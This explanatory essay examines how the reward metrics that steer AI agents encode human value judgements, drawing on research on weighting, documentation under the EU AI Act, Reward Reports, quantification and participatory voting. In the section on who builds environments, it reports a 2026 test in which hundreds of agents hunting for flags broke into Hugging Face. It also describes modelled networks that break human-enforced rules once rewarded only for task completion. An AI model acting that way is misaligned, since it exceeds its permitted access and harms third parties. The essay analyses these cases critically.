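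This is evidence that the weights had no large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one, because most of the intervals extend about 0.05 in each direction. Elsewhere in the same paper, with many more runs, telling agents to maximise the reward lowered their final quality by 0.04 to 0.05, which Tsymbalov and colleagues treat as a meaningful loss.

The weights also had little opportunity to affect the agents. The researchers showed the model its reward as feedback while it worked, but did not train it on the reward. They separately told it how accurate its predictions were, so an agent whose reward ignored performance could still see how well it was predicting. At the end, the evaluation software picked the agent's most accurate attempt, whatever the reward. This makes it less surprising that the code-only reward did as well as the standard one.

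A second analysis suggests that training could give a different answer. Tsymbalov and colleagues recalculated the rewards for 3,360 finished runs under each weighting. Within a task, the average rank correlation between the reward and the final quality was 0.24 when the reward counted only performance, and 0.05 when it counted only code. A model trained on the code-only reward would get very little guidance towards accurate predictions.

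Neither Dawes's work nor this test shows which quantities belong on the list. Dawes thought experts were good at choosing what to measure and much worse at combining the measurements, so his case for simple weights relies on somebody having chosen the quantities well. Tsymbalov and colleagues set each of their three weights to zero in some versions, but they never added a fourth quantity, and they always judged the outcome by accuracy.

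The system's developers acknowledge that it doesn't yet check for fairness or proper handling of personal data. Suppose an agent's predictions about bank customers are accurate overall but much worse for recent immigrants. All 15 rewards and the hidden test could miss this. Similarly, an agent rewarded for low carbon dioxide would ignore methane whatever weight its designer gave carbon dioxide.

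## Does measurement expose the judgement or hide it?

An agent rewarded for low carbon dioxide will ignore methane until somebody notices the omission and can change the reward. Defenders of metrics can argue that people notice such omissions more easily in a written rule than in thousands of scattered ratings. Critics reply that a number looks so impartial that people stop asking who chose the metric.

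Suppose an auditor wants to know how much weight a health agent gives to its users' partners. If the agent was trained on a metric, she can read the weight in the formula. If it was trained on ratings from 500 people, she has to find pairs of plans that differ mainly in their effect on partners and compare the scores, which gives her an average over many raters, some of whom never thought about partners at all.

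But if the designer forgot about partners, the formula will omit them rather than list them with a weight of zero, and the auditor will notice only if she thinks of partners herself. The formula also doesn't show why sleep has a weight of 0.5. She also needs to know the designer's reasons and what else the designer considered including.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education and credit assessment. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, in wording that predates amendments of July 2026, sets out what developers must include in the technical documentation they keep. They must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and explain their key design choices, including their assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used. They must also explain why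 their performance metrics are appropriate and record relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

If the act covers the school's Spanish agent, its developer would have to document that the agent maximises exam marks and justify using marks as a measure. A regulator would then have good reason to ask about the examiner who deducts points for Caribbean pronunciation.

A developer could still reveal very little by writing "The system optimises learning outcomes", which answers the question about optimisation without disclosing that anyone chose between marks and enjoyment. The annex requires developers to record trade-offs, but only those in the technical solutions they adopt to meet the act's requirements. It isn't clear that this covers giving up an hour of music a week for 7 extra marks. The documentation is also meant for regulators, so parents may never see it.

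Developers don't have to comply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the compliance date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. An ordinary fitness assistant may not count as high-risk.

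### Reward Reports

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) went further by proposing that developers voluntarily document what a reinforcement learning system optimises before they release it, so that designers and regulators can discuss the choice. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues turned this into a document that developers keep revising. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, the aims of the optimisation, the people and institutions it affects, the implementation, the evaluation and the maintenance.

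The developer lists the measures in the reward, explains why it included them and where the criteria came from, and says how it combined several terms into one number. It also names the quantities it monitors but doesn't reward, and explains why. In another entry, the developer names anyone the system affects whose interests it left out of scope. There, the designer of the exercise metric would have had to write something about partners or leave a blank that a reader could question.

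Gilbert and colleagues give the example of Los Gatos, a Californian town where routing software contributed to traffic jams by sending drivers along a short cut that couldn't take so many cars. They add that the same traffic model would produce different routes if it minimised fuel instead of travel time. But a designer could weigh fuel against travel time without considering the people who live beside the short cut. A system can also change its surroundings in ways that nobody predicted. Developers therefore say in advance when they will revisit the report and what would make them do so sooner, such as a demand from a stakeholder group with the power to require an audit. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it.

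Gilbert and colleagues write that for many systems the design of a reward "amounts to a political decision". They produced a sample report with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in August 2022. The report included questions about which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. The sample shows that developers can write such reports, but Gilbert and colleagues didn't test whether writing one leads a developer to choose a different reward or whether it helps outside readers find mistakes sooner.

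### Why institutions turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter gives a reason to doubt that developers will use metrics mainly to reveal their judgements. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argues that outsiders' distrust often leads institutions to adopt strict numerical rules. Experts with a secure position can appeal to their professional judgement, but those under attack need a method that seems to leave nothing to their judgement, so that they can present a decision as the result of a calculation.

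One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. The Corps had to show that a project's benefits would exceed its costs, and its methods became more formal as rival agencies and other opponents challenged its projects. Its engineers still had to decide which benefits to count and what they were worth. Porter calls the ideal behind such methods mechanical objectivity, which means following rules to keep personal preference out.

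An AI company has the same incentive. "Our agent maximises measured health" is easier to defend than "we think a point of sleep is worth half a point of fitness", even if both describe the same reward. The Corps's figures hid some judgements, but its opponents could dispute others partly because the Corps had written the figures down. A rule that applies to every project also makes it harder for an official to favour a friend.

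### Quantification fixation

Porter explains why institutions adopt numbers, but how numbers affect an individual's choice is a question for experiments. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants.

In the first, 1,000 people chose between two hotels, one with a higher rating and a higher price. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Each cash symbol stood for $100 and each star for one rating point, so both groups had roughly the same information. Of those who saw the ratings as numbers, 51.6 per cent chose the higher-rated, more expensive hotel, compared with 33.0 per cent of those who saw the prices as numbers.

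Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation: people favour the option that does better on whatever they see as a number. They report its size as Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Choice | What participants traded off | h |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Price and rating | 0.379 |
| Property | Annual tax and distance from the centre | 0.363 |
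| Restaurant | Cost and travel time | 0.598 |

Perhaps people assume that if somebody bothered to put a number on something, it must be important. The restaurant experiment tested this. When cost was in figures, 72.4 per cent of participants said cost mattered more than travel time. When travel time was in figures, 76.4 per cent still said cost mattered more. The format therefore changed which restaurant people chose without much changing what they said they cared about.

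Chang and colleagues think the effect occurs mainly because numbers are easier to compare. It was weaker when they made the numbers harder to process. It also appeared in real donations to charity and in a hiring task with money at stake. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more prone to it, but measured skill with numbers made no difference.

None of the participants designed a reward, but people who review a metric often face the same mixture of figures and words. A report on programme A might list the user's gain as 6 points of fitness and the partner's loss as "gave up running". If the reviewers behave like the hotel customers, they will give the partner's loss too little weight even though it is reported. In one experiment with 2,000 people, choices differed when one quality was in figures and the other in words, compared with when both were in the same form. So the reviewers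 might judge better if everything were described in plain words.

### How data scientists settle on a target

People who build prediction systems have to choose a proxy, much as reward designers do. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they choose one. The interviews took place between September and December 2023 and lasted about an hour. Participants described a past project and then worked through a hypothetical one.

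Their first concern was validity, or whether the quantity captured the right concept. They weighed this against how well a model could predict the quantity, how simple it was to explain and maintain, what it would cost to collect, and whether other schools or hospitals could use it. They were often stricter about prediction than about validity, which was easier to relax because no single score measures it. For prediction, one used a firm cut-off of 0.7 on a common performance measure, on which guessing scores 0.5.

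One researcher wanted to predict the complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. This proved hard to predict, so the researcher switched to kidney function, which was so closely related to the blood measurements already in the data that it wasn't clear whether the model was really predicting anything. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter with a model for use in a clinic.

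Another data scientist had a model that combined several signs of student engagement. Colleagues distrusted it when it contradicted their belief that a new product feature had worked, so the data scientist used a single outcome they regarded as "hard data", despite thinking the combined model was in some ways more valid. This fits Porter's account, because the team preferred the cruder number for looking less like somebody's opinion.

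The study can't establish how often convenience decides the target, because Guerdan and colleagues don't give a count and recruited participants through their own professional networks. All the participants had to use existing data, and in several projects they lowered their standard of validity to get better predictions or a simpler model. But some data scientists refused to compromise. One abandoned a tool for detecting coeliac disease because all its training data came from patients who already looked ill to their doctors, while the clinic wanted to use it on everybody.

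A reader of the finished diabetes model would see that it predicts kidney problems, but not that heart disease had come first. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion before they start. A team that later lowers its standard for validity will at least have to notice the change.

Even a published formula can mislead if its name promises too much. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, examine research that measures ideas such as novelty and creativity in texts. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, and the researcher takes the distance between two lists as the measure. If c stands for the part of the list that reflects the concept and z for everything else, such as topic and style, then even in the best case, where the two parts are cleanly separate,

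distance² = (difference in c)² + (difference in z)²

In an invented example, one essay expresses a new idea in familiar words and scores 5, with 4 points for the idea and 1 for the wording. Another dresses up an old idea in jargon from a different field and scores 9, all of it for the wording. An agent rewarded for this kind of "creativity" would learn to write jargon. Li and colleagues found that researchers had used nearly identical measures for different concepts, some of them contradictory. Anyone could have read the formulas, but the judgement lay in the step from "distance" to "creativity", which many papers took without enough testing.

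### Who builds the environment

An agent's reward also depends on the environment it learns in, which people have to build too. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes environments in which people judge what the agent does from a sandbox, which people have "designed but do not judge". In the sandbox, an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task.

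In their model, many copies of an agent face the same situation, and each either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. The environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it reproduce. If the environment rewards the task with probability p, and a share f of the copies chooses the task, the population's long-run growth rate is a constant plus

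p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

A population grows fastest when f, the share of the time it completes the task, equals p, the share of the time people reward the task. If people reward the task 80 per cent of the time, the fastest-growing population completes it 80 per cent of the time and follows the rule otherwise. In the sandbox, p is always 1, so the fastest-growing population always completes the task, even if that means breaking a rule.

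Most of Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards resemble the sandbox: people decide how to score the agent, then leave the scoring to run. Brennan and colleagues discuss a case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a cybersecurity test and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Success meant capturing a "flag", a piece of data hidden in a target program. For 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, the intended route to the flag was closed. Brennan and colleagues don't claim to know how the agents came to behave as they did. But whoever built the test had rewarded completion alone and included many tasks that the agents couldn't complete in the intended way, and the formula "+1 for each flag" would show neither fact.

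Specialist companies now sell training environments to AI developers, so the engineers who write a scorer may not work for the company that releases the agent. Annex IV requires developers of high-risk systems to describe how they used tools from third parties, which might reveal some of the choices those engineers made.

The order of training affects whose judgement lasts. Brennan and colleagues first rewarded small neural networks in an environment that represented human judgements, then moved them to a sandbox. After an average of 3.5 sandbox examples per situation, networks that learned only from the newest example were more than 97 per cent likely to break rules that people had always enforced. After 21, a network that kept rehearsing its whole history broke them only about 12 per cent of the time. If large models behave similarly, which nobody has yet shown, the designer of the last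 environment could undo what earlier judges had taught.

Having humans judge every case would not make the reward transparent either. A reward frequency of 80 per cent could mean that all the judges agree the task should come first in four cases out of five, or that four-fifths of them always put the task first and the rest never do. The agent learns the same behaviour from both groups, although the second contains a serious disagreement. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency doesn't show who evaluates the agent or by what criteria, and that it need not reflect everyone's preferences equally.

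### Letting stakeholders set the weights

Alexandrova wanted the people affected by a measure to help test the values behind it. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried something similar with an algorithm in WeBuildAI, a project they described in 2019. They worked with a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to organisations such as pantries. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of how they thought donations should be shared out, deciding, for example, how much further a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood. As *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains, each person's model then ranks the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings.

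Lee and colleagues reported that participation made the distribution of food fairer. It also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had been making decisions, which supports the claim that writing a judgement down makes it easier to examine. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm's results closer to local values. It adds that people tend to trust AI tools more when they understand how and why the tools use certain data, but that repeated consultations with no visible result may tire them. Greater trust is welcome only if the algorithm deserves it, and Porter's history shows that institutions also seek trust for its own sake.

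The participants set the weights, while the researchers designed the procedure that turned those weights into a decision. The choice of voting rule can matter a good deal. Under the Borda rule with three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Suppose that five people rank three pantries for a van-load of bread:

| Ranking | People | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
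|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B gets the bread, although three of the five people ranked A first and A would have won a simple majority vote. The Borda rule favours B because nobody ranks it last, and a designer who wanted to avoid giving anyone their worst option might prefer that. The designer could not learn which rule to use by surveying how the five people weigh distance against poverty.

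Participants can also help set the rules before a vote. *Komitee Equal Shares*, a method for dividing a public budget, lets residents discuss projects as well as vote on them. Residents also choose weights for different kinds of impact, which affect how much the discussion counts relative to individual votes. According to *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), the community therefore "co-designs the parameters of the allocation rule before it runs". This is a larger role than answering a satisfaction survey, but someone still has to propose the rule.

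*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* acknowledges this limit in its own work. The researchers combined components from many contributors, but they assembled and ran the systems themselves and say they did not put collective governance into practice. They also note that decisions could give more weight to larger contributors. For example, if a food charity measured contributions by the tonne and weighted votes accordingly, a supermarket would outvote the pantries.

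The list of options can matter as much as the votes. If pantry C closes for the week and drops off the list, A beats B by three points to two. The bread now goes to A, even though nobody had ranked C first and nobody has changed their mind about A and B.
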